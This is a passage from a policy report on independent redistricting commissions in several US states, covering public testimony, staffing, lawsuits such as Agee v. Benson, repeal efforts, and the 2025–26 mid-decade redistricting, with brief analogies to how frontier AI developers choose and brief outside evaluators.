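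The ruling also came late, so the public learned what the lawyers had said when there was little time left to act on it. The commission had published its final candidate maps on 12 November and planned to vote by the end of the year, and any new map would have needed another 45 days of public comment.

### How commissioners weigh testimony

California's next commission faced the same problem as the first. In 2021, it received nearly 40,000 pieces of testimony. Sadhwani believes much of it, especially towards the end, was a thinly disguised attempt to help a party or protect an incumbent. Some regular callers used several phone numbers, and the commissioners came to recognise their voices.

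One way to test a request is to check whether the person applies the same principle elsewhere. The mayor of San Jose objected when a draft split his city among four congressional districts. Sadhwani noticed he didn't complain about the splits in the state Assembly map, and suspected he wanted a congressional seat to run for. The commission examined his proposal and its effects on the rest of the state, then rejected it.

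Commissioners also relied on organisations they trusted. Sadhwani had worked for an Asian American civil rights group, and several colleagues had similar backgrounds. Civil rights groups sent them legal arguments and draft maps, sometimes pointing out things the commission's own lawyers had missed. Sadhwani admits that some of this testimony seemed partisan and that other commissioners might have trusted it less. Relying on trusted groups saves time, but it can also lead commissioners to favour witnesses they already sympathise with.

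Sometimes the motives were mixed. Black leaders in Los Angeles campaigned to keep two congressional districts where Black voters could elect their preferred candidates. Two Black congresswomen, Maxine Waters and Karen Bass, held those seats. Sadhwani asks whether their testimony was meant to protect the voters or the incumbents. Either motive would have led to the same request, and the commission kept both districts.

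Commissions also hear more from people who can afford to take part. In 2011, California's commission stopped publishing formal drafts partway through its work and moved its remaining meetings to Sacramento. It streamed the meetings online, but a lawyer at the Asian Pacific American Legal Center told ProPublica that his group couldn't afford to send people there. The James Irvine Foundation, a charity, had granted $3.3 million to support public participation by the time the first commission's work was largely over. The money paid for training and for offices where anyone could use mapping software, and conservative activists used the Berkeley office heavily.

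### Staff and consultants

Mac Donald, the 2011 commission's lead mapping consultant, describes another kind of influence. The California secretary of state's office used ordinary state hiring procedures to recruit the commission's executive director, so the public couldn't see or comment on the candidates. The commission also hired its chief lawyer without public input. None of its staff of at least 12 had worked on redistricting before.

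These staff members wrote the invitation for mapping firms to bid. They capped the contract at $500,000, a figure the executive director said came from a potential bidder. At a public hearing, the same bidder suggested $600,000 to $1 million. Mac Donald believes the low cap kept national firms from competing. Only two teams applied, and critics accused both of partisan bias.

The commission then interviewed the two teams in public and received hundreds of comments about them. It rejected one bid for failing to disclose required information about donors and hired Mac Donald's firm. Mac Donald therefore has an interest in defending that choice, but her account of the earlier steps doesn't make the commission look good. By the time the public could comment, closed-door decisions had already narrowed the options to two.

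People who sort information also gain influence. The 2011 commission assigned two members with different affiliations to read the comments from each region and report on them, and the others deferred to their judgement. The pairing guarded against a one-sided summary, but staff had trouble keeping track of written comments, so the rest of the commission couldn't easily check what the pair had left out.

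By 2021, California's commission had more experience to draw on, but it still had few experts to choose from. It received one application for its line-drawing contract. Three teams applied for its legal work, and only one included a voting-rights expert licensed to practise in California. Publishing the contract and interviewing applicants in public doesn't help much when only one applies.

In Washington, the staff who drew the maps worked for the parties in the legislature, and the commission's chair had no authority over them. An AI evaluator is in a similar position if it relies on information the developer selected, even if it can publish its report without redactions.

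### Does openness make agreement harder?

Openness costs money. California's first commission was officially estimated to cost about $3 million, but it cost more than $10 million. Almost a third of the actual cost went to selecting commissioners and writing regulations.

Openness can also make members less frank. A party negotiator who offers a concession in public risks objections from supporters and further demands from opponents. The Washington Supreme Court described redistricting by party appointees as a process in which "negotiation and compromise is necessary", and the state's commission reached its deal in private. Even citizen commissioners may speak more guardedly in public, as the lawyers' advice in Michigan shows.

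California's experience suggests that private talks aren't always necessary. In 2021, its commissioners drew their maps live, arguing over small changes while people watched and called in, and adopted them unanimously. A community they had to split on one map often stayed whole on another. But no commissioner was there to negotiate for a party, so California's success doesn't show that Washington's appointees could have reached a deal in public.

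Sadhwani had doubts about the process by the end, and writes that hidden partisans had pushed the commissioners around "like pawns". Then, in October 2022, someone leaked a recording of Los Angeles city council members making racist remarks as they privately discussed how to protect their seats in the city's redistricting. Sadhwani concluded that bargaining over districts is unavoidable but does less harm in public.

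Washington will test this in 2031, when party appointees are due to negotiate under the new rules. If they deadlock, the state supreme court will draw the map. They could also return to bargaining in private, and the public might not find out until the new map is in use.

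## What does exposure to lawsuits do to a commission?

Lawsuits have corrected unlawful maps drawn by commissions, but politicians have also used lawsuits to attack the commissions. In Ohio, judges repeatedly rejected a commission's maps but couldn't put a lawful one in place. The outcome depends on who may sue and on what grounds, how closely the judges examine the map, and what they can order.

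| Case | Who sued | The complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015) | The state legislature | Only the legislature may draw congressional districts | The commission kept its power |
| *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016) | Arizona voters | The commission made districts unequal in size to help Democrats | The map stood |
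| *League of Women Voters of Ohio v. Ohio Redistricting Commission* (2022) | Voters and campaign groups | The maps favoured Republicans | The court rejected maps five times but could not replace them |
| *Agee v. Benson* (2023) | Black voters in Detroit | The commission sorted voters by race | The commission had to redraw 13 districts |

### The rules that decide a case

In federal court, a voter who says that mapmakers sorted people by race can challenge only the district where that voter lives. In the Michigan case, the court refused to consider House District 13 because the plaintiffs who had lived there had since moved, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Agee, Jr. v. Benson*. The court also dismissed the challenges to two other districts because some of the same plaintiffs had already lost in state court. Colorado's supreme court reviews every commission map automatically,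 without needing a plaintiff.

The grounds for suing in federal court are limited too. Federal judges have not heard complaints of partisan gerrymandering since 2019, and they can't enforce a state's own redistricting rules. Michigan's constitution, for example, forbids maps that favour incumbents. When voters objected to a redrawn map on that ground, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan said in *Agee v. Benson* (2024) that federal judges could intervene only if a map violated federal law.

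Judges normally presume that mapmakers acted in good faith, so the challenger has to prove otherwise. If the challenger proves that race was the main reason for a district's boundaries, the state must show that it had a compelling reason to use race and used it no more than necessary. This test is called strict scrutiny.

A court that finds a violation usually bans further elections in the unlawful districts and gives the original mapmakers the first chance to fix them. If they fail, the court can impose its own map, often one drawn by a special master, though some state constitutions don't let courts impose maps.

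### Michigan's Detroit districts

In December 2023, three federal judges struck down 13 of the state legislative districts that Michigan's citizen commission had drawn around Detroit, seven in the House and six in the Senate. Writing for the court, Judge Raymond Kethledge (2023), in *Agee v. Benson*, traced the violation to the commission's own experts:

1. The commission wanted to comply with the Voting Rights Act, so a political scientist, Lisa Handley, estimated how large a share of a district's voters had to be Black for their preferred candidates to win.
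2. She analysed 14 statewide elections, 13 of them general elections. Black voters had shown no clear preference in the only primary, so it played no part in her estimate.
3. Democrats easily win general elections in Detroit, so the Democratic primary decides who takes the seat. Her data couldn't show whether Black voters' candidates would win it.
4. Handley said that 35% to 40% might be enough, but she told commissioners she wasn't advocating those figures. The commission's voting-rights lawyer, Bruce Adelson, treated them as targets and warned that going much higher would be illegal packing.
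5. The commissioners lowered the Black share by stretching districts north from Detroit into mostly white suburbs, over the objections of Detroit residents.

At the start of 30 September 2021, the voting-age population of House District 7 was about 76% Black. By 5 October the share was below 40%, and in the final map it was 44%. At a hearing that February, David Becker, a former Justice Department lawyer, had warned the commission about the weakness in the data and told it to look at primary results.

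The commission argued that it had good reason to think the Voting Rights Act required lower percentages of Black voters. Kethledge replied that the US Supreme Court had mentioned in 1986 that packing could violate the relevant part of the Act, but had never found a district unlawful for that reason. The commission's targets also left Black voters in the minority in every district at issue, in a city that was nearly 80% Black.

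The judges could trace all this because the commission had worked in public, and the court quoted at length from its roughly 10,000 pages of transcripts. Judge Janet Neff agreed with the result but thought the opinion too harsh on the commissioners and their advisers. She noted that earlier maps had often followed the lines of historical segregation, and that nobody would ever know why because legislators had drawn them in private. An open commission is therefore easier to sue successfully than a secretive legislature, even if the legislature behaved worse.

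### Redrawing the districts

The commission voted in early January 2024 to appeal to the US Supreme Court, which refused on 22 January to pause the ruling. By then, the commissioners had decided to redraw the affected areas from scratch, with racial data switched off in the mapping software wherever possible. A new voting-rights lawyer checked their work only after they had a draft. The court appointed one expert to review the result and another to draw a House map in case the commission failed.

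The commission published ten House plans and chose one called "Motown Sound", which 106 of the 174 speakers at its Detroit hearings had mentioned favourably. It completely redrew six of the seven unlawful House districts and changed eight neighbouring ones to make room. The table shows the Black share of the voting-age population in the seven districts.

| House district | Map of 2021 | Map of 2024 |
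|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 36% |
| 7 | 44% | 58% |
| 8 | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 39% | 44% |
| 11 | 43% | 67% |
| 12 | 41% | 46% |
| 14 | 41% | 14% |

The number of majority-Black House districts in the Detroit area rose from six to eight when the commission ignored race in drawing them. Its earlier attempt to comply with the Voting Rights Act had spread Black voters more thinly.

The judges approved the House map in March 2024 and a new Senate map that July. They had already refused to order special elections, so Michigan used the unlawful House districts for one election, and senators elected from the unlawful districts in 2022 kept their seats until the regular election in 2026.

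### Arizona's unequal districts

A map can favour a party by putting more people in some districts than in others, since each vote counts for less in a more populous district. In 2012, a group of voters claimed that Arizona's commission had done this to help Democrats. The most and least populated state legislative districts on its map differed by 8.8% of the average district's population, or about 19,000 people.

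In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for all eight sitting justices that a population gap of less than 10% between the largest and smallest districts does not by itself require the state to justify the map. The challengers had to show that improper motives more likely than not predominated, and they failed because the evidence suggested that the commission had mainly been trying to comply with the Voting Rights Act.

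The trial court found that partisanship "played some role", but the commission won because partisanship wasn't the main reason for the unequal districts. The ruling therefore doesn't show that the map was neutral.

### An attack on the commission itself

Arizona's legislature had already tried to take the drawing of congressional districts away from the commission. The US Constitution says that the "Legislature" of each state sets the rules for congressional elections. Republican legislative leaders argued that voters therefore had no right to give the job to a commission, however fair its maps were. PBS reported that they sued after the commission's 2012 congressional map produced four safe Republican seats, two safe Democratic seats and three competitive seats, and Democrats won all three competitive seats that year.

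Arizona's legislature first had to show that it was entitled to sue. According to SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the court, the justices agreed that it was, because the commission had taken over a substantial part of the legislature's authority. They then ruled five to four for the commission. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that "Legislature" means a state's power to make laws, which Arizona's voters share through ballot initiatives. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that the word means the elected body.

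PBS counted 13 states whose efforts to limit partisan influence were at stake. One more vote for the legislature could have ended the commission's control of congressional maps, and the commission could not have resolved the complaint by improving its procedures.

Lawsuits can also protect a commission from politicians. The Arizona Supreme Court reinstated Colleen Mathis in 2011 after the commission sued over her removal, and Utah voters later sued their legislature for weakening a commission they had approved.

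### Ohio's rejected maps

A seven-member commission draws Ohio's state legislative maps. Its members are the governor, the state auditor, the secretary of state and four people chosen by the legislature's party leaders. In 2021, five of the seven were Republicans. The state constitution says that no map should primarily favour a party, and that each party's share of seats should closely match its statewide support.

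The commission passed its first map by five votes to two, and the Ohio Supreme Court struck it down in January 2022. Loyola Law School, which tracks redistricting cases, lists the dates that followed:

| Map | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 September 2021 | 12 January 2022 |
| Second | 22 January 2022 | 7 February 2022 |
| Third | 24 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 |
| Fourth | 28 March 2022 | 14 April 2022 |
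| Third again | 5 May 2022 | 25 May 2022 |

The Senate president, a member of the commission, described the fourth set of maps as "probably 97%" like the third, according to Court News Ohio's *Fourth Attempt at State House and Senate Maps Unconstitutional*. Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor, a Republican who voted with the court's three Democrats, called the decision to resubmit the third map "a stunning rebuke of the rule of law", Smyth reported for the Associated Press in *Ohio's high court rejects latest GOP-drawn Statehouse maps*.

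But the Ohio constitution bars courts from imposing a legislative map the commission hasn't approved. After each rejection, the state supreme court could only order the commission to meet again and adopt a lawful map (Supreme Court of Ohio, 2022). It refused to hold the commissioners in contempt. Three justices thought even the rejections went too far, including Patrick DeWine, whose father, Governor Mike DeWine, sat on the commission.

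With an election approaching and no lawful map in place, a federal court said in April that it would impose the third map if the state had no valid one by 28 May. This gave the Republican commissioners a reason to wait, since one of their own rejected maps would take effect if they did nothing. Ohio held its 2022 elections on the third map. In September 2023, the commission unanimously adopted a fifth plan, and the litigation ended that November.

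After retiring from the court, O'Connor helped lead a campaign to replace the politicians with 15 citizens: five Republicans, five Democrats and five independents. Voters rejected the proposal in November 2024, by about 54% to 46%. The official ballot description said the new commission would be "required to gerrymander". Frank LaRose, the secretary of state, chaired the board that wrote the description and also sat on the existing commission.

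Ohio's court examined the maps closely and ruled against them every time, but it had less effect than the federal court in Michigan, which had a backup map ready. New York's highest court also had a remedy in 2022, when a special master drew a map to replace the legislature's.

### How the fear of a lawsuit shapes a map

Commissions change their maps to avoid legal trouble before anyone sues. In 2011, Arizona still had to get the Justice Department's approval for its new map by showing that it didn't weaken minority voters' position. The commission aimed for ten districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates, the same number as before. When a statistician warned that the department might not count all ten, the commissioners unanimously strengthened minority voters' position in two of them.

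They then disagreed over District 8, which leaned Republican. A Democratic appointee asked for changes to make it more competitive, and the Republicans objected. A voting-rights specialist then said the changes might let the commission claim an eleventh such district and improve its chances of approval. Mathis supported the changes only after that, and they passed three to two. The commission later concluded that District 8 didn't qualify. The lawyers' advice about an uncertain rule may have been honest, but it also gave one party a respectable reason for a change it already wanted.

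Lay commissioners find it hard to question their lawyers' advice. One Michigan commissioner, Erin Wagner, testified that they were "13 citizens that didn't know what we were doing" and naturally leaned on experts. When residents complained about the Detroit districts, the lawyers could answer that federal law came first. The commission followed the lawyers' advice in order to stay out of court, and in doing so produced the evidence that the plaintiffs used.

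A commentary in CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation, claims that legal advisers pushed that state's commissions too, emphatically telling members to maximise ethnic communities' chances of electing representatives, even if this meant ignoring city and county lines.

In a brief to the US Supreme Court, 18 current and former commissioners from Arizona, California and Colorado say they took a more selective approach, looking in each place for evidence that minority voters and their neighbours preferred different candidates (Independent State Redistricting Commissioners, 2025). California's commission didn't find enough evidence in Kings County in 2011, but did in 2021. The commissioners were defending their own work, but these examples suggest that California's commission wasn't simply maximising everywhere.

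### Who pays for the defence?

Redistricting cases need specialist lawyers and statisticians, and a commission may have finished most of its work by the time it has to hire them. In the Detroit case, Michigan's commission used two private law firms, while the state attorney general's office represented the secretary of state.

The constitutions of Michigan and California require the legislature to provide enough money to defend the commission's maps. Arizona's commission may sue if its funding is inadequate, and it can choose its own lawyers instead of relying on the attorney general, an elected politician. These rules matter because the legislature that controls the money may want the commission to lose, or may itself be the plaintiff, as it was in Arizona. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it depended on a developer to pay for its defence against that developer.

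### How commission maps have fared in court

Citizen commissions in three states have a good record in court. According to the commissioners' brief, every substantive challenge to the maps that Arizona and California drew after the 2010 census failed. Nobody challenged California's 2021 maps in court, and Colorado's maps went through only the automatic review. The commissioners call this record "something of an anomaly nationwide". They also cite rulings that legislatures in Alabama and Mississippi had violated the Voting Rights Act in parts of their states.

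Michigan and Washington don't fit this pattern. Federal judges ruled against both states' legislative maps over race, not party advantage. In New York and Ohio, judges struck down maps because they favoured the party in control. This suggests that taking power away from one party reduces the legal risk over party advantage but doesn't remove the risk over race. There are too few cases for a reliable success rate, and the number of lawsuits also depends on what each state's law allows and how much the losing side has to gain.

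### What the latest Voting Rights Act ruling changes

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* made it much harder to win a case under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bans discriminatory district maps nationwide. Under the earlier test, voters had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, and that the group and the white majority consistently voted for different candidates. They also had to show a continuing effect of discrimination, but not that the mapmakers intended to discriminate.

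The court ruled six to three that a state violates Section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Challengers use example maps to show that another minority district is possible, and those maps must now ignore race and meet all the state's legitimate goals, including political ones. Challengers must also show that party loyalty doesn't explain the difference in how racial groups vote.

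Louisiana drew a second majority-Black congressional district because a federal judge had ruled that its earlier map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court called the state's attempt to comply understandable but unconstitutional. A commission that considers race on its lawyers' advice, or even to satisfy a court, can therefore still lose a lawsuit.

Commissions may be more exposed to lawsuits than legislatures are. A legislature accused of sorting voters by race can answer that it was sorting them by party, which federal courts allow, but a citizen commission whose rules forbid favouring a party can't use that defence. Before the ruling, the commissioners warned the court that they couldn't "unlearn" what they knew about their communities, and that a stricter rule on race would bring many more lawsuits.

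Washington's legislative map is already back in dispute. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals ruling that had upheld the court-ordered replacement for the commission's map, and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Callais*. The Campaign Legal Center's *U.S. Supreme Court Sends Washington State Legislative Map Case Back to Court* (2026) notes that the replacement was drawn without considering race.

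Stateline's *Supreme Court voting rights ruling set to reshape local power* reported that Warren Petersen, the Republican president of Arizona's Senate, wants new congressional and legislative maps. The state's commission can't meet again before the end of the decade without a court order. Petersen said he was prepared to sue to get the districts redrawn, though he didn't expect new maps before 2028.

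## What happens when politicians take the power back?

Politicians who can't beat a commission in court can try to change the law that created it. How hard that is depends on the kind of law. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes, but some states protect statutes that voters passed by ballot initiative. A commission in the state constitution is usually the hardest to remove because voters have to approve the change, though legislators can often put the question to them.

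| Legal footing | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | Iowa, 1980 | The legislature has left it in place |
| Statute passed by voters | Utah, 2018 | The legislature gutted it in 2020, and courts restored it in 2025 |
| Constitutional amendment | Missouri, 2018 | Voters repealed it in 2020 |
| Constitutional amendment | California, 2008 and 2010 | Voters set aside the commission's congressional map in 2025 |
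| Constitutional amendment | Virginia, 2020 | Voters agreed to bypass the commission in 2026, but a court voided the result |
| Constitutional amendment | Colorado, 2018 | A court kept proposals to bypass the commission off the 2026 ballot |

Iowa's procedure has lasted the longest despite having the least legal protection. Its legislature has had little recent reason to repeal it, since Republicans held all four of the state's congressional seats when the latest wave of redrawing began in 2025. New York's legislature had a stronger motive in 2022, and it overrode its own 2% limit on changes to the commission's maps.

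### Utah's voter-passed statute

Utah voters passed Proposition 4 in November 2018 by 6,944 votes out of about a million. It created an advisory commission and required the legislature to explain why if it rejected the commission's maps. The legislature could not draw a map that unduly favoured a party, and voters could sue if it did.

In 2020, the legislature replaced Proposition 4 with a law that kept the commission but dropped these limits. The group behind Proposition 4 had negotiated the new law with legislators, who could otherwise have repealed the measure outright. The next year, the legislature ignored the commission's maps and passed its own, which split Salt Lake County, the centre of Democratic support, among all four congressional districts.

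The League of Women Voters and others sued. In July 2024, the Utah Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the legislature could not weaken a voter-approved redistricting reform without showing a compelling government interest, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *State Legislative Update*. The change must also be narrowly tailored to that interest. Federal courts apply a similar test to districts drawn by race. The ruling protects only voter initiatives that reform the government.

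Legislators tried to overturn the ruling with a constitutional amendment on the November 2024 ballot. The courts voided it because the ballot summary was misleading and the legislature had not met the constitution's requirement to publish the text in newspapers.

In August 2025, trial judge Dianna Gibson ruled for the League, and the legislature had to draw a new map. On 10 November she rejected that map and chose one the plaintiffs had submitted, which had a safe Democratic district in Salt Lake County. Republicans appealed in state and federal court and lost both times.

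Opponents of Proposition 4 then collected more than 200,000 signatures to put its repeal on the November 2026 ballot. Utah requires a minimum number of signatures in 26 of its 29 state Senate districts, so supporters of Proposition 4 could stop the petition by persuading people in a few districts to withdraw their names. By 26 March, the petition no longer met this requirement.

Proposition 4 therefore survived, but Utah held its 2022 and 2024 elections on a map that the legislature could pass only by discarding the proposition. In 2026, Democrats won one of the four seats on the court's map, although they received slightly more votes statewide than Republicans. With a swing that large, they might have done just as well on the old map, which spread their voters across four districts.

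The rules for ballot measures are still changing. In *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state*, Gehrke (2026) reported early returns from November showing voters rejecting, by 62% to 38%, a lawmaker's proposal to require 60% support for initiatives that raise taxes. Voters appeared to be approving a second amendment that would end the newspaper requirement, removing one of the two grounds on which the courts stopped the legislature in 2024.

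### Missouri's constitutional amendment

Missouri's 2018 reform had stronger legal protection than Utah's but lasted only two years. About 62% of voters approved the constitutional amendment, which covered state legislative districts. It required a non-partisan state demographer to draft the maps, and commissions of party nominees could change them only if 70% of their members agreed. The demographer had to bring the efficiency gap as close to zero as practicable.

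Legislators put a replacement on the November 2020 ballot. It abolished the demographer's role, returned map drafting to the commissions and moved partisan fairness to the end of the list of criteria. It also allowed an efficiency gap of up to 15%, nearly twice the 8% at which Stephanopoulos and McGhee wanted courts to presume a state house map unconstitutional.

The replacement also banned lobbyists' gifts to legislators, which the 2018 reform had capped at $5, and slightly lowered the limit on donations to state Senate candidates. A state appeals court rewrote the ballot summary to state that the measure would change the process voters had approved in 2018. The measure passed with 51%, so the popular ethics rules may have made the difference.

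Missouri's voters repealed the 2018 reform before any demographer had drawn a map under it, so they never saw how it worked. Because the reform was a constitutional amendment, legislators couldn't repeal it on their own. But they needed only a majority in each chamber to ask voters to repeal it, and they could choose what else to put in the question.

### The cost of restraint by one side

Missouri's repeal concerned only its own legislature, but a congressional seat gained in one state counts towards control of the U.S. House of Representatives. In the summer of 2025, President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their congressional map in the middle of the decade to protect the party's narrow House majority. In August, Texas enacted a map designed to gain Republicans five seats.

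An invented example shows the pressure this puts on other states. Party A controls one state and Party B controls another. Either can gain five seats by gerrymandering, but each party considers the drawbacks, such as lawsuits and angry voters, as bad as losing one seat. The table shows the result for Party A.

| | B restrains itself | B gerrymanders |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0 | −5 |
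| A gerrymanders | +4 | −1 |

Whatever Party B does, Party A is better off gerrymandering. The same is true for Party B, so both gerrymander and end up at −1, although both would prefer zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A commission in Party A's state stops Party A from drawing the districts there, but Party B can still draw them in states where it controls redistricting. Voters in Party A's state get a fairer map, but the House becomes less favourable to Party A. As this becomes clear, Party A's supporters have more reason to give up the commission, much as a frontier AI developer has reason to withdraw a voluntary safety commitment that its rivals don't share.

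In 2025 and 2026, Democrats more often had to take power back from a commission before redrawing congressional maps, because several of the states they controlled, including California, Colorado and Virginia, had given congressional redistricting to commissions, while Republican-controlled Texas and Florida had not.

The example treats each party as a single player, but individual politicians sometimes refuse to follow their party. In December 2025, 21 Republicans in Indiana's Senate joined all ten Democrats to reject a map aimed at the state's two Democratic seats. Trump had threatened to support their primary opponents, and five of the seven who sought renomination in 2026 lost. In Maryland, the Democratic president of the state Senate, Bill Ferguson, blocked a vote on his own party's proposal, according to Brookings' *Will Virginia be the final mid-decade redistricting battle*. Without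 a commission, restraint depends on politicians like these being willing to risk their seats.

### California's Proposition 50

California's commission is part of the state constitution, so Democrats could not replace its congressional map with an ordinary law. Instead, the legislature put a constitutional amendment on the ballot as Proposition 50. This required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Democrats held enough seats to pass it without Republican votes. On 4 November 2025, 64.4% of voters approved the amendment, along with a new map that aimed to give Democrats five more seats.

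The new map lasts through the 2030 elections, and the commission is due to draw the next one after the census. The commission's maps for the state legislature stayed in force.

Critics saw Proposition 50 as a betrayal of the reform. Californians had created the commission because politicians have a stake in district lines, and the legislature took over the congressional map as soon as the commission's independence put the majority party at a disadvantage. The new map aimed to cut Republicans from nine of the state's 52 seats to four, though Trump had won about 38% of the state's vote in 2024. Those Republican voters had no control over what Texas did. And if one emergency justifies setting the commission aside, politicians can find another. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the former Republican governor who had campaigned for the commission, opposed the measure.

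Supporters saw Proposition 50 as a limited answer to other states' gerrymanders and gave it the official title "Election Rigging Response Act". California voters had created the commission and chose to suspend part of its work, whereas Texas never asked its voters about its new map. The measure has an end date and gave legislators no power over their own districts. Sara Sadhwani, who had helped draw the map that Proposition 50 replaced, supported it. An Associated Press analysis, published by Sentinel Colorado, found that the Republicans' 220–215 majority in 2024 almost exactly matched the two parties' shares of the vote, so supporters could argue that Texas had upset a fair national result and California was restoring it.

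Voters approved the change, so politicians did not take the power back by themselves. But voters could only accept or reject a single map drawn by one party, and a majority can approve a map that treats the minority unfairly. The commission is due to redraw the congressional districts in 2031, when it will become clear whether the change was temporary. The legislature could ask voters for another exception before then, particularly if other states are still gerrymandering.

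### Virginia and Colorado

Virginia's constitution is harder to change quickly. The legislature must pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between, before voters decide. The state's redistricting commission had deadlocked in 2021 and left a court to draw the maps. Democrats wanted to bypass the commission in time for the 2026 elections. They first passed their amendment on 31 October 2025, four days before an election, and passed it again on 16 January 2026.

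The amendment let the legislature redraw congressional districts only if another state had done so outside the normal cycle, and only until October 2030. The accompanying map favoured Democrats in ten of the 11 districts, compared with the six they held. On 21 April 2026, 51.7% of voters approved the change, whereas about 66% had voted to create the commission in 2020. More than a million fewer people voted in 2026, so the difference may partly reflect who turned out.

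On 8 May, the Virginia Supreme Court voided the amendment by four votes to three. Early voting was already under way when the legislature first passed the amendment, so the judges ruled that no full election had taken place between the legislature's two votes on it. The ruling took away as many as four seats that Democrats had been counting on, according to PBS's *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight*. A week later, the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. In November, Democrats still won eight of the 11 seats on the map that the Virginia court's experts had drawn in 2021.

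Supporters of Colorado's Democrats proposed ballot initiatives that would have allowed mid-decade redistricting and replaced the commission's map for the 2028 and 2030 elections. The state's delegation was split four to four, and CBS News' *Colorado Supreme Court rejects efforts to put redistricting on the ballot* (2026) described the goal as winning seven of the eight seats.

On 29 June 2026, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down the proposals because the state constitution limits each initiative to one subject. Supporters had drafted a single amendment that did both things, and a pair of initiatives that would take effect only if both passed. The court rejected both versions, along with identical Republican-backed initiatives on the same grounds, according to ABC News' *Colorado court rejects ballot initiatives aimed at redrawing congressional districts* (2026).

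Neither court ruled that a state must keep its commission. Virginia's legislature could start again early enough to satisfy the election requirement, and Colorado's campaigners could ask voters to allow mid-decade redistricting first and approve a map later. The procedural rules delayed both proposals, which mattered because each depended on a particular election.

### How many seats were at stake?

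The table shows how many seats each party hoped to gain from the new maps. The Republican figures add up to 16, matching PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, which reported that Democrats hoped to gain up to six seats from California and Utah.

| State | Who adopted the map | Seats hoped for | Used in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Legislature | 5 Republican | Yes |
| Florida | Legislature | 4 Republican | Yes |
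| Ohio | Commission of politicians | 2 Republican | Yes |
| North Carolina | Legislature | 1 Republican | Yes |
| Missouri | Legislature | 1 Republican | No |
| Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee | Legislatures | 1 Republican each | Yes |
| California | Legislature and voters | 5 Democratic | Yes |
| Utah | Court | 1 Democratic | Yes |
| Virginia | Legislature and voters | 4 Democratic | No |

The day after Virginia's vote, Oppenheim (2026) wrote in *After Virginians vote for new congressional map* that the parties could be heading for a draw. The table shows that Democrats then hoped for ten seats and Republicans for nine. Within six weeks, Virginia's court had taken four seats off the Democratic total, and the Voting Rights Act ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* had allowed new maps in the South. Those maps, together with Florida's, raised the Republican total to 16.

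Opponents of Missouri's congressional map gathered more than 300,000 signatures to force a referendum, and in September the US Supreme Court blocked the map for the coming election, according to NPR's *Supreme Court blocks Trump-backed Missouri congressional map* (2026). On 3 November, about 62% of voters in this Republican state rejected the map in the referendum. The demographer post that Missouri abolished in 2020 could not have prevented the map, because the reform that created the post never covered congressional districts.

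Democrats won at least 257 House seats in November, their highest total since 2008. Bisognano (2026), in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme*, counted no net Republican gains in any state with a new Republican map. Bisognano, who leads the Democratic Party's redistricting committee, compared the result with the seats each party held before, and so attributes to the new maps losses that the national swing would have caused anyway. In North Carolina, the count includes six lost Republican seats, but Democrats won most of their new seats there in districts that the legislature had not changed.

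A better comparison applies the same votes to the old maps. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) did this for the election-news site Votebeat and found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have on the 2024 maps. The new lines helped them in Texas and Florida but may have backfired in North Carolina. In *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, Cameron (2026) reported for Newsweek that the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai had also predicted before the election that Republicans would do worse without the new maps.

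Several seats made no difference to control of the House in 2026, but they could have in a closer year. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 percentage points to win a majority under the old maps and by 4.9 points under the new ones. A swing between those two figures would have given Democrats the House under the old maps but not under the new ones. The calculation came before the court blocked Missouri's map, so the 4.9-point figure was probably a little too high.

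Democrats might likewise have won some of the five targeted seats in California under the commission's map, given how good the year was for them. Proposition 50 protected them in case the election was closer, but it also put a partisan map in place for three elections.

### Raising the bar for repeal

A state can protect a commission by requiring more than a simple majority to change the state constitution. Colorado requires 55% for most amendments. That threshold would have stopped Missouri's repeal and Virginia's amendment, which passed with less than 52%, but not Proposition 50. It would also make new commissions harder to create. If the same threshold had applied to statutes in Utah, Proposition 4 would have failed.

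A higher threshold for repeal also leaves the incentive to repeal in place. If only some states restrain themselves, making repeal harder keeps their voters at a disadvantage for longer. A national rule would avoid this by binding both parties at once, and the US Constitution lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections. In 2021, the House passed a bill that would have required independent commissions in every state with more than one district, but Republicans blocked it in the Senate. A party that expects to gain from unrestricted redistricting has good reason to oppose such a law, and the 2026 maps gave Republicans several seats that they might not have had under a national rule.

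## Who chooses, pays and briefs the evaluators of frontier AI today?

Developers mostly choose, pay and brief the evaluators of their own models. Politicians who wanted to override a redistricting commission usually had to win over voters or judges, because the law had taken away their power to draw the maps. Frontier AI developers have given up much less control. The company that built a model normally decides whether outsiders evaluate it, who they are and what they may see. It often has a say in what they publish, and it decides what to do about their findings.

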